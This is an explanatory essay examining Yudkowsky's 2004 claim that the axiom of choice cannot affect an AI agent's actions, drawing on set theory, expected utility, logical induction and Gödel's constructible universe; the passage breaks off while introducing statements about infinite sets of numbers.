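# Whether mathematical statements with no effect on an agent's actions have meaning for it

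## The question and the mathematics behind it

On 18 August 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that some mathematical questions have no content for an artificial agent because no answer to them would change what the agent does. The example was the axiom of choice, a principle about picking one member from each of many sets, which most mathematicians accept and use. The argument is one paragraph of Yudkowsky's *Re: All is countable* (2004), a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. It connects two usually separate subjects, the philosophy of mathematics and decision theory. The philosophy of mathematics includes a long dispute over what it means to call an axiom true when the other axioms cannot settle it. Decision theory is the study of how beliefs and goals together determine what an agent should do.

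### The argument of 2004

The message concerns an imagined system that Yudkowsky called a Really Powerful Optimization Process, meaning an AI that is extremely effective at steering the world toward some goal. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In a well-designed system of this kind, flipping any stored bit should change what the system does in the world, or at least the probabilities of what it does.
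2. Suppose the system believes the axiom of choice, and someone flips a bit so that it no longer does. Its actions stay the same, and so do their probabilities.
3. The axiom therefore lies outside the system's concepts. Nobody could even translate the question "is the axiom of choice true?" into its language.
4. The only mathematical questions worth acknowledging are those that can affect an action of such a system.

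Yudkowsky says that step 1 is a good guideline and not a theorem. He anticipates the engineering objection that a sensible designer would store information redundantly, so that one flipped bit did no damage. He answers that the flipped bit would still affect probabilities. If a system keeps three copies of a fact and goes by the majority, corrupting one copy changes nothing immediately, but it leaves the system one error away from getting the fact wrong.

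Step 2 includes the qualifier "as far as I can tell", and the message contains no proof of it. Whether the step is correct is a mathematical question.

Step 3 involves a belief that the agent stores but that has no effect on its actions, which seems to be a counterexample to step 1. Yudkowsky keeps the guideline anyway. Since it describes good design, the natural reading is that the designer should have left out a bit with no effect, and without that bit the agent has no means of posing the question. The agent can still ask whether a given human believes the axiom. Yudkowsky's example is a system that would have reason to care what people think because its goals derive from the collective wishes of humanity. He compares this to asking whether people believe in free will.

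The message was a reply to Christian Szegedy, who had suggested that mathematical statements have different degrees of "absoluteness", roughly their relevance to the existing world. Szegedy ranked five of them, from most absolute to least:

| Statement | Szegedy's reason for its place |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | Indisputable, partly because it has no "for all" or "there is" in it |
| There is no odd perfect number | One example would refute it |
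| There are infinitely many primes | A concrete machine can generate them |
| Every Goodstein sequence stops | No example can refute it, and no sequence of objects can support it |
| The axiom of choice | No example can refute or support it, and it seems to carry no information about the real world |

The second entry concerns perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Szegedy wrote "There is an odd perfect number", but the reasoning that follows fits the denial, that there is none. If an odd perfect number existed, a finite calculation would confirm it, and any reasonable set of axioms is strong enough to prove it by that calculation. So if the axioms could neither prove nor disprove the statement, there could be no such number. Szegedy took this as a sign that the statement is fairly absolute.

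Yudkowsky agreed with Szegedy about the bottom of the list but not about the entry above it, since an agent might need to know whether a physical computation of a Goodstein sequence (a list of whole numbers that follows a simple rule) will ever stop. Yudkowsky therefore draws the line between relevant and irrelevant mathematics within the mathematics of infinite sets, counting some consequences of set theory as relevant but not the axiom of choice.

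### Infinite set atheism

Yudkowsky described the argument as the hidden motivation behind "infinite set atheism", a half-joking name for his doubts about infinite sets. Zack M. Davis's wiki entry *Infinite Set Atheism* at first defined it as doubt that any infinite set exists. A later version narrowed this to doubt that the physical universe contains infinite sets of things. It also said that Yudkowsky had not claimed to be a finitist, someone who rejects the mathematics of infinite sets as incorrect.

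Yudkowsky gave the reasons for these doubts in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *I think komponisto is a little confused about the discredited status of intuitionism*. He had never observed a large cardinal (an enormous infinite set whose existence the standard axioms cannot prove). First-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, cannot distinguish different sizes of infinity. Ordinary operations such as comparing sizes also break down for infinite collections, so he could not compare two infinite populations of observers to work out the probability of being in one of them. He weighed these reasons against the apparent existence of continuous quantities in physics and the usefulness of set theory in proving results about Goodstein sequences. He concluded that an AI probably does not need to reason about large infinities, and possibly not about any infinities,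 to deal with reality.

Earlier in the thread, someone asked which nonconstructive entities (objects that mathematicians prove to exist without showing how to build them) an AI would need to reason about. A defender of mainstream mathematics replied that an AI doing mathematics needs the same ones as human mathematicians. The defender granted that this might sound like begging the question, and it somewhat does, because the dispute is over why anyone needs them.

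The 2009 position is weaker than the 2004 one, because an agent might manage without infinite sets and still behave differently if it had them. The 2004 argument requires that the axiom of choice make no difference at all. It is also about that one axiom, while the 2009 comment is about infinity in general, and most of the comment's reasons would apply equally to set theory without the axiom of choice.

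### What the axiom of choice says

A choice function for a collection of nonempty sets assigns to each set one of its own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives the example of a collection containing {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. The first two sets have one member each and the third has two, so there are exactly two choice functions. The axiom of choice states that every collection of nonempty sets, however large, has at least one choice function.

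The axiom of choice is needed only when there are infinitely many sets and no definite rule for choosing an element from each. For finitely many sets, the other axioms of set theory already prove the result, since one can pick from the sets one after another until they run out. For infinitely many pairs of distinct real numbers, the rule "take the smaller one" is enough. But if each pair consists of two arbitrary sets of real numbers, there is no obvious rule for choosing between them.

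Bertrand Russell's *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) gives the standard illustration of the axiom of choice. A millionaire owns infinitely many pairs of boots and of socks, one pair of each for every natural number. He can select one boot from every pair by taking all the left ones. But the two socks in a pair are alike, so there is no obvious rule for choosing between them. Without the axiom, we cannot be sure that a set containing exactly one sock from each pair exists, or that the socks can be lined up in a sequence and counted.

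Russell adds, in a passage most retellings omit, that a rule can always be found for real socks because they are objects in space. One can fix a suitable point and take from each pair the sock whose centre of mass is nearer to it. The difficulty is real only for objects with no such distinguishing feature, and Russell asks for "a little goodwill on the part of the reader" in treating socks as such objects. This is some way from Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it points in the same direction, since physical things tend to have properties that a rule can use to choose between them.

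Ernst Zermelo formulated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that any set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. Critics such as Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue objected that the axiom asserts that choice functions exist without giving any way to define one. It also has strange consequences. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that fit together again as two balls of the original size, though no physical cut could produce these pieces. Most mathematicians came to accept the axiom because they could prove so much with it. Joan Bagaria, a set theorist, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that working without choice is "like doing math with your hands tied behind your back."

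### Axioms, models and independence

Set theory represents every mathematical object, including numbers, functions and geometric figures, as a set. Its axioms specify which sets exist. For example, for any two sets there is a set containing just those two, for any set there is a set of all its subsets, and there is at least one infinite set. The usual list of axioms is called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC, which became the standard system once John von Neumann had contributed the last of the other axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory*.

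Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a much more modest system whose only objects are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover adding one, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Both PA and ZFC are first-order systems, which means "for all" and "there is" range over the objects of the theory (numbers in PA, sets in ZFC), not over collections of those objects.

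A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. One set of axioms can have very different models. *All is countable* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written two days before the message about choice, uses an example of this sort. The real numbers and the complex numbers both obey the ordinary rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, but only the complex numbers include a number whose square is −1. So the ordinary rules can neither prove nor refute the statement "some number squared equals −1", since a proof would mean it was true in both structures and a refutation would mean it was false in both.

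Mathematicians call such a statement independent of the axioms, and the same method shows that the axiom of choice is independent of ZF. In 1938 Kurt Gödel published a proof that, if ZF is consistent, it has a model in which the axiom of choice is true. The model is built in stages, each admitting only sets that can be defined in terms of what came before. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that, if ZF is consistent, it also has a model in which the axiom is false. He showed that the axiom can fail even for an infinite sequence of pairs of sets of real numbers, which is about the closest mathematical equivalent of Russell's socks.

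*Large infinities and definable sets* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2026) surveys axioms that assert the existence of very large infinite sets. Some of the strongest contradict the axiom of choice, and set theorists disagree about whether these are consistent even with ZF alone. The place of choice in the foundations of mathematics is therefore still a subject of research, even though its independence from ZF has been proved.

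Models also explain the title of the 2004 thread. A set is countable if one can pair off its members with the natural numbers. The real numbers are too numerous for this, so they are uncountable. Yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* sets out, any countable list of first-order axioms that has an infinite model also has a countable one. Yudkowsky asked whether any physical experiment could reveal to the inhabitants of a universe that it was uncountable, or whether the theorem ruled this out. He reached no firm answer in the message, but he was already asking how a mathematical difference could affect an observation, and the argument about choice extends that question to actions.

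### Arithmetical statements

The other axioms cannot settle the axiom of choice, but that alone does not make it idle. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements open. These include statements about what particular computer programs will do, which an agent could certainly care about.

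A more useful distinction is between arithmetical and non-arithmetical statements. A statement is arithmetical if its quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is", range only over natural numbers. The standard example is "This program never halts". It means "for every natural number n, the program is still running after n steps", and a finite calculation can check this for any particular n. In the message of 16 August, Yudkowsky wondered whether asking if a process *ever* halts counts as a physical experiment, since an observer can only check whether it has halted by some particular time. Even so, an agent could encounter each of those checks.

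The first four statements on Szegedy's list are arithmetical, and only the axiom of choice is not. It applies to all collections of sets, including those too large and too irregular to encode with natural numbers, and running a program cannot test it.

### Agents and expected utility

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses among actions according to its beliefs and its goals. The standard theory represents beliefs as probabilities and goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average value of its outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

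EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent takes the action for which this sum is largest.

Mathematical beliefs can enter the sum like any others. Suppose a ticket costs 3 and pays 10 if a certain 300-digit number is prime, and the agent's utility equals the money it gains. If the agent gives the number an even chance of being prime, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so it buys. If it first runs a test and learns that the number is not prime, the expected utility falls to −3 and it declines. The agent acts differently only because its belief about the number changed. For the axiom of choice to matter in this way, believing or disbelieving it would have to change some probability or utility in the sum enough to change which action has the highest expected utility.

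### Effect, meaning and worth

Yudkowsky's paragraph moves quickly from how an agent behaves to what the agent can mean, and then to which mathematics deserves attention. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether the axiom of choice affects an agent's actions is a question for mathematics and engineering. The answer may depend on the agent's tasks, values and design. One convincing case of an agent that acts differently because it believes the axiom would refute step 2 as a general claim.

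Step 2 alone does not answer the philosophical question of whether the axiom has meaning for the agent. Concluding that it has no meaning because it has no effect requires a further premise, the effect criterion: a statement has meaning for an agent only if it can affect what the agent does. Many people who have thought about the axiom would reject that premise. Zermelo considered the axiom an unquestionable truth. Russell thought mathematicians should record the assumption and its consequences without supposing that they could know whether it was true. His view implies that the axiom has meaning, because one can be ignorant of the answer to a question only if the question makes sense.

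Whether the axiom is worth thinking about is a practical question that depends on the effort required and what is at stake. A statement can affect an action and still not be worth settling, as when the prize in the bet on the prime is a penny and the test takes a week. It is harder to say whether a statement with no direct effect on action could be worth studying. The defender of mainstream mathematics in the 2009 LessWrong thread thought it could, arguing that physicists have repeatedly had to replace their models of the world, and that pure mathematics prepares for those replacements before anyone can tell which parts of it the new models will use.

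## How to test whether a mathematical belief affects what an agent does

Yudkowsky claims that an agent would act the same with or without the axiom of choice. There are two natural ways to make "act the same" precise. One is to change a belief the agent has stored and see whether its behaviour changes. The other is to ask how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned whether the belief is true before acting. The two tests often agree, but each can detect effects that the other misses.

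### The flip test

A usable test has to change the belief everywhere the agent stores it. Flipping one bit, as in the 2004 message, is not enough if the agent keeps several copies of each fact. The test also has to cover many situations, because most beliefs matter only occasionally. For example, an agent's belief about the melting point of lead has no bearing on its next chess move.

Let *B* be everything the agent believes, and let *B′* be the same beliefs with the statement *s* changed. For each situation *e* that the agent might face, compare the probability of each action *a* before and after the change, and take the largest difference. Then average over the situations:

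Flip effect of *s* = Σ P(*e*) × max | P(*a* | *e*, *B*) − P(*a* | *e*, *B′*) |

An effect of 0 means that, in every situation the agent might meet, it would act the same way with or without the belief. Yudkowsky expects this result for the axiom of choice.

The test uses only the agent's behaviour, so it works even on a system whose goals nobody can write down. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much a change in behaviour matters. Flipping a belief that changes which of two identical pens a robot picks up counts as much as flipping one that changes whether the robot shuts down a reactor.

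### The value of knowing the answer

The second measure takes the stakes into account. Suppose the agent could learn whether *s* is true before it chooses. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action once the agent knows the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best action now:

VOI(*s*) = P(*s*) × max EU(*a* | *s*) + P(not *s*) × max EU(*a* | not *s*) − max EU(*a*)

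Each "max" selects the best available action. The result is never negative, because an agent that knows the answer can still do what it would have done without it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. The formula leaves out the resources the agent uses to compute the answer, so their value has to be subtracted from the result.

As in the earlier bet on a prime number, a ticket costs 3 and pays 10, but this one pays if a certain program halts. The agent gives halting a probability of 0.2.

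| | Probability | Buy | Decline | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts | 0.2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Buy, for 7 |
| It never halts | 0.8 | −3 | 0 | Decline, for 0 |
| The agent does not know | | 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1 | 0 | Decline, for 0 |

If the agent learns the answer first, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.4. Without the answer, it declines and gets 0. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.4 to learn the answer.

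The same ticket shows how the two measures can disagree. The agent buys only if it thinks the probability of halting is above 0.3. Lowering its belief from 0.2 to 0.1 has no flip effect, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 has the largest possible effect. The value of information varies more smoothly. It rises from 0, when the agent is certain the program never halts, to 2.1 at a probability of 0.3, where buying and declining look equally good. Then it falls back to 0 as the agent becomes certain that the program halts.

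An agent that is certain the program never halts sees no value in finding out, because it estimates the value of information from its own beliefs and so expects to gain nothing from checking. Yet it would buy the ticket if someone flipped that belief. The flip test is therefore better for beliefs that an agent holds with certainty. Yudkowsky's example seems to be one of these, since he imagines a system that simply believes the axiom.

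The size of the second measure also depends on an arbitrary scale. According to *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can multiply all of an agent's utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing what they represent. Multiplying the utilities by 4 turns the 1.4 into 5.6. But a measure of zero stays zero on every scale, and that is the value that matters for Yudkowsky's claim.

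### Putting the axiom of choice in the program's place

Now let the question be whether the axiom of choice is true, with a probability of 0.5. The agent can still buy the ticket on the program. Suppose the axiom affects neither the payoffs nor the chance that the program halts. Then buying has an expected utility of −1 whether or not the axiom is true, so declining is best either way. The value of information is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0, and it is zero for any other probability of the axiom. The flip effect is also zero, because the agent declines in both cases.

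This zero follows directly from the supposition, so the calculation is not evidence that Yudkowsky is right. Whether any outcome depends on the axiom is still an open question. When the outcome is a program's behavior, mathematicians can look for a proof that it doesn't depend on the axiom.

A bet meant to make an agent's actions depend on a mathematical statement needs an observable trigger for the payout, and the agent needs beliefs about that trigger rather than the statement. For example, if a ticket pays 10 if the axiom of choice is true, someone has to decide when to pay. If a panel of set theorists decides, the agent needs to predict the panel. If the ticket pays when someone proves the axiom from ZF, it never pays (assuming ZF is consistent), because no such proof exists. Yudkowsky also replaces the axiom with something observable when he lets an agent ask whether humans believe the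 axiom.

### Uncertainty about mathematical truths

In the halting example, the code already determines whether the program halts, yet the table lists "halts" and "never halts" as two ways the world could be, like rain and sunshine. If the program never halts, there is no possible world in which it does, so the first row of the table describes an impossible situation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematical truths. By the laws of probability, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

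Learning a provable fact has zero value for a reasoner that already knows all of them. Questions about digits and halting programs would then score the same as the axiom of choice, so the measure could not be used to make the distinction Yudkowsky wants.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that such a loss shows irrationality only if the person is in a position to see it. The worlds that count are therefore the ones the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, even if logic excludes some of them. An agent that has not worked out what the program does can still treat both answers as possible. When it finds a proof, it discards the worlds where the other answer holds, much as it would after watching a coin land. The formula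 for the value of information then works as before.

The axiom of choice has the opposite problem, because both answers make sense without impossible worlds but no proof from ZF can rule out either one. If ZF is consistent, it has models where the axiom is true and models where it is false. The formula compares the agent's position before and after it learns the answer, and no proof from ZF would take the agent from the first position to the second. One can still calculate the value of getting the answer from an imaginary oracle, and the zero above is that value.

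### What a flip does to the agent's other beliefs

The flip test assumes that one can change a single belief without changing any others. Suppose an agent knows a program's code and has stored the fact that the program halts after 1,000 steps. If someone changes this to "the program never halts", the agent's beliefs contradict each other, because the agent can still derive the old answer from the code.

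In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that reasons by unrestricted deduction from contradictory beliefs could prove both that the ticket will earn it a million and that it will lose a million. An agent that only looks up stored answers would decline the ticket. The test would mostly measure how each design handles contradictions.

People can usually reason well about what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false. Mathematicians asked this about Fermat's last theorem tend to give a specific answer about elliptic curves, which are central to its proof, rather than reply that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability among those a good reasoner should have, but they consider it unclear whether their own method provides it.

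Independent statements largely avoid this problem. If ZF is consistent, an agent can switch from the axiom of choice to its negation without contradicting itself. The flip test therefore makes more sense for the axiom of choice than for most mathematical beliefs.

A fair test that replaces the axiom of choice with its negation must also remove everything the agent derived from the axiom. Suppose the agent has separately stored Zermelo's theorem that every set can be well-ordered. This theorem implies the axiom because, given any collection of nonempty sets, one can well-order all their members together and choose the first member of each set. If the theorem stays in place, it contradicts the negated axiom.

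Yudkowsky writes that after the flip the system "does not believe in" the axiom, which could just mean that it drops the belief without adopting the opposite. Dropping a belief can never create a contradiction. If the belief is a provable fact, though, dropping it may change little, since the agent can prove the fact again when it needs it and will only take longer to decide.

### What counts as an action

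An agent that accepts the axiom of choice might find a short proof of something it needs, while an agent without the axiom might reach the same conclusion a second later. It is debatable whether this delay counts as an effect on action, and speech raises a similar question. If an honest agent stops accepting the axiom, its reply when asked whether it accepts it changes from "yes" to "no". Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim of no difference is therefore false for any agent that truthfully reports its mathematical beliefs.

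He presumably did not mean to count such replies. But the test must exclude some physical differences anyway. A memory cell that holds a 1 differs physically from one that holds a 0, so every stored bit would pass if all physical differences counted. A sensible rule is to count a difference in speech or timing only if it leads to an outcome that the agent values differently. The value of information already works this way, since a reply has no value if nothing the agent cares about depends on it.

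Computing time is harder to exclude, since even a second may matter to an agent with a deadline. Yudkowsky treats saved effort as a reason to prefer one set of axioms to another. He points out that an agent using Peano arithmetic would have to prove separately that each Goodstein sequence it meets stops, while an agent using ZFC could prove it once for all of them and remember the result. By that standard, the axiom of choice would be relevant if it saved an agent enough work, and the message contains no argument that it doesn't.

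### Logical induction

Hacking's proposal allows an agent to give halting a probability of 0.2, but it does not explain why 0.2 would be more reasonable than 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a method called logical induction. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities as proofs come in. They describe it as a market that opens once a day:

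1. A slow but reliable prover publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. The reasoner posts a price for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 20 cents represents a probability of 0.2.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that must work out its orders in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.
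4. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is still consistent with the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. The trader could lose at most what it spent before the proof appeared, so it exploits the market.

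*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a reasoner as a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy "with finite risk tolerance" can earn unbounded profits by trading at the reasoner's prices. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes this condition as a weak version of the traditional argument about losing bets. The condition protects the reasoner only against opponents with limited computing power, so the reasoner does not have to know every theorem in advance.

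Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a reasoner that meets this standard. Their algorithm works through a list of all the polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On each day *n*, it finds prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, so this limit means that none of them can.

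Prices that balance the market exist because traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Without this rule, traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, so no price would balance the market. With gradual orders, there is a price between buying and selling at which a trader does neither, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that balancing prices exist for all the sentences at once.

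A logical inductor often assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims long before a proof is found. If there is no fast way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that one of those digits is a 7. Given an easily generated list of programs that all halt, it learns to expect them to halt, however long they take to run.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also doesn't make decisions or select which sentences to evaluate. It could supply the probability of 0.2 in the halting bet, but another part of the agent would have to calculate that the answer was worth 1.4.

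### The price of a sentence that no proof will settle

Suppose the prover uses the axioms of ZF, and that ZF is consistent. The prover will then never publish the axiom of choice or its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the axiom's price still converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The price cannot tend to 0, because a trader with one dollar could then exploit the market. The trader would buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar in total. Since ZF cannot refute the axiom, on every day there is a consistent assignment that makes it true, under which each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, while its losses could never exceed a dollar. A similar argument with a trader who sells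 shares shows that the price cannot tend to 1. These arguments apply only to the limit. The price could still be 0 or 1 on any particular day, because a logical inductor remains one even after changing its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days.

The trader in this argument never collects its profit, because no proof will ever show that its shares pay. The result therefore depends on the rule for valuing shares, which counts a sentence as possibly true until someone refutes it.

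The rule is useful because it lets traders correct inconsistent prices. If the axiom costs 20 cents and its negation 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Every consistent assignment makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth $10 either way. Trades like this force the two prices to add up to a dollar in the limit, but they do not determine what each price is. Garrabrant and colleagues give a minimum and a maximum for the axiom's price, which depend on the length of the shortest program that writes out the axiom. That still leaves a range of possible prices, and no future observation will show which was best.

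One can interpret the price as a probability over models. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that consistent probabilities for the sentences of a theory always correspond to a probability distribution over its models. A limiting price of 40 cents would mean that 40% of the probability lies on models of ZF in which the axiom of choice is true. For Peano arithmetic, Yuan interprets such probabilities as uncertainty about which model is the real system of natural numbers. For ZF, the corresponding uncertainty would be about which model is the real universe of sets. Anyone who doubts that there is one real universe of sets will reject this interpretation, but can treat the 40% as a way to keep the prices consistent with one another.

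The price also offers a clean way to carry out the flip test. One can condition a logical inductor on the axiom, which means considering only the cases where it is true, then do the same with its negation, and check whether the two resulting inductors would lead an agent to act differently. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning on a sentence produces another logical inductor, for the old axioms plus that sentence. This is much less useful for the negation of a theorem, because adding it makes the axioms inconsistent. When a sentence has a price of 0, their definition gives everything a probability of 1 conditional on it, which repeats the problem that everything follows from a contradiction.

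The axiom of choice is a less straightforward case than the earlier zero suggests. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the program never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, so the price of "it halts" also stays above 0. The prices can be consistent with one another and still link this sentence to the axiom of choice. For example, the probability of halting could be 0.2 given the axiom and 0.4 given its negation. An agent that relied on these numbers would decline the ticket that costs 3 and pays 10 if the program halts when given the axiom, and buy it when given the negation. If the agent gave the axiom a probability of 0.5, learning whether the axiom holds would be worth 0.5 to it.

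No proof would support such a link, and it would be reasonable to regard it as a flaw in the agent. The link also fades if the ticket has an expiry date. This can be any computable time limit, however fast it grows from day to day. A logical inductor for a consistent theory learns that the program will not halt within the limit, whether the theory includes the axiom of choice or its negation. An agent would therefore learn to decline expiring tickets in both cases.

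## Why the axiom of choice cannot change what any program does

Yudkowsky gave no proof that an agent would act the same with or without the axiom of choice, but logicians had worked out most of a proof decades earlier for decisions that depend on what computer programs do. ZFC is conservative over ZF for arithmetical statements, meaning that ZF proves every arithmetical statement that ZFC proves. Adding the axiom of choice therefore never settles a new question about whether a program halts or what it outputs.

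The logician Georg Kreisel pointed this out in 1956, in a review of a book on another subject. In *Eliminating AC*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Enayat (2013) quotes the passage and names Kreisel as the first person known to have recorded the result. In *Eliminability of AC*, Zach (2008) reports that the set theorist Robert Solovay also credits Kreisel with a similar observation. Kreisel obtained the result from the model Gödel used in 1938 to show that the axiom of choice is consistent with ZF.

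### The constructible universe

Set theorists often picture the universe of sets, called V, as growing in stages. It starts with nothing, and each stage adds every set whose members all appeared at earlier stages. After the finite stages 0, 1, 2 and so on comes stage ω, then ω + 1, and so on without end. The numbers that label the stages are the ordinals.

Gödel's model, the constructible universe or L, uses the same ordinals but adds fewer sets at each stage:

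- L₀ is empty.
- The stage after L_α contains exactly those subsets of L_α that a formula can define. The formula may mention particular members of L_α, and its quantifiers range only over L_α.
- A stage with no immediate predecessor, such as L_ω, collects everything from the stages before it.

A set belongs to L if it appears at any stage.

At the finite stages the restriction makes no difference, because a formula can define any finite set by listing its members. Set theory represents 0 as the empty set, 1 as {0}, 2 as {0, 1} and so on, so every natural number appears in L at some finite stage. L and V first differ at stage ω + 1, where V adds all of the uncountably many sets of natural numbers, while L adds only the definable ones, such as the set of even numbers and the set of primes. There are only countably many of these, because there are only countably many formulas. More sets of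 natural numbers enter L at later stages, but ZF neither proves nor disproves that every set of natural numbers eventually does.

The axiom of choice holds in L because every set in L can be described by the stage at which it first appears, a formula that defines it, and the earlier sets used in that formula. These descriptions put all the sets of L in order. Sets from earlier stages come first. Sets from the same stage are ordered by where their formulas appear in a fixed numbered list. If the formulas are also the same, the sets are ordered by the earlier sets used in them, which already have an order. Every nonempty set in L therefore has a first member, and taking the first member of each set gives a choice function for any collection of nonempty sets in L.

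Gödel also proved that L satisfies all the axioms of ZF, and his proof assumes only ZF. Someone who doubts the axiom of choice can therefore accept that it is true in L. The continuum hypothesis is true there too. It states that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the natural numbers or with all the real numbers, and ZFC can neither prove nor refute it. Everything below about removing the axiom of choice from proofs about programs also applies to the continuum hypothesis.

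### The same natural numbers

L may lack many of the sets in V, but it has all the natural numbers, and they add and multiply as they do in V. An arithmetical statement is only about these numbers and operations, so it is true in L exactly when it is true in V. Logicians call a statement with this property absolute.

The statement "this program never halts" is true in L if and only if it is true in V, because L contains every natural number n, and checking whether the program is still running after n steps gives the same result in L as in V.

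Many statements about larger sets are not absolute. If V contains a function that pairs off a set's members with the natural numbers and L does not, that set is countable in V and uncountable in L.

This argument also works in models of ZF that contain nonstandard natural numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, a program that actually runs forever may count as halting after a nonstandard number of steps. This is how an arithmetical statement that ZF leaves open can be true in one model and false in another. But the L inside a model has the same natural numbers as the model, including any nonstandard ones, so the same arithmetical statements are true in both.

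### Removing the axiom from a proof

Suppose ZFC proves an arithmetical statement *S*. The following steps show that ZF proves it too:

1. Take any model of ZF. The axiom of choice may be true or false in it.
2. Carry out Gödel's construction inside this model. The resulting L is a model of ZFC.
3. Since ZFC proves *S*, *S* is true in this L.
4. The L and the model around it have the same natural numbers, and *S* is arithmetical, so *S* is true in the original model.
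5. The original model could have been any model of ZF, so *S* is true in all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a first-order theory has a proof from its axioms. ZF therefore proves *S*.

One can also convert the ZFC proof directly, without mentioning models, by changing "for every set" to "for every set in L" and "there is a set" to "there is a set in L". Logicians call this relativising the proof to L. Each axiom of ZFC becomes a theorem of ZF, including the axiom of choice, which now means only that choice functions exist in L. The conclusion becomes "*S* is true in L", which ZF proves equivalent to *S*.

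So if ZF leaves an arithmetical statement open, adding the axiom of choice leaves it open as well. The previous section described an agent whose estimate of a program's chance of halting depended on the axiom of choice. If ZF with the axiom can prove that the program halts, or that it never halts, ZF can prove the same thing without the axiom.

Kreisel applied the result to homotopy groups, algebraic objects that describe the ways of mapping spheres into a shape. Mathematicians of the time had calculated the sizes of some of these groups by applying the axiom of choice to enormous vector spaces. The size of such a group can be expressed as an arithmetical statement, so the results do not depend on the axiom. The Riemann hypothesis also has an arithmetical form, so any proof of it in ZFC can do without the axiom.

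McLarty (2013), in *Three answers on AC in arithmetic*, calls the conversion "a bit technical" and expects that most number theorists who care would rather just know it is always possible. Anyone reading the proofs in a first graduate course on number theory can see that they are explicit calculations that never use the axiom. The published proofs of the Mordell conjecture, a theorem about the rational solutions of certain equations, are harder to check because they use a general lemma about rings (systems with addition and multiplication) that depends on choice. McLarty thinks one could probably define the required objects explicitly for the particular rings involved, but does not think anyone can yet claim to know this from inspecting the proofs.

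### Statements about infinite sets of numbers

An agent might also care about questions that no arithmetical statement expresses. Suppose a robot has to keep a reactor within safe limits forever, and its designer asks whether any policy would succeed against every infinite sequence of sensor readings. A policy specifies a response to each finite history of readings, so one can encode it as a set of natural numbers, and one can encode an infinite sequence of readings the same way. The question then quantifies over sets of natural numbers as well as over the numbers themselves.

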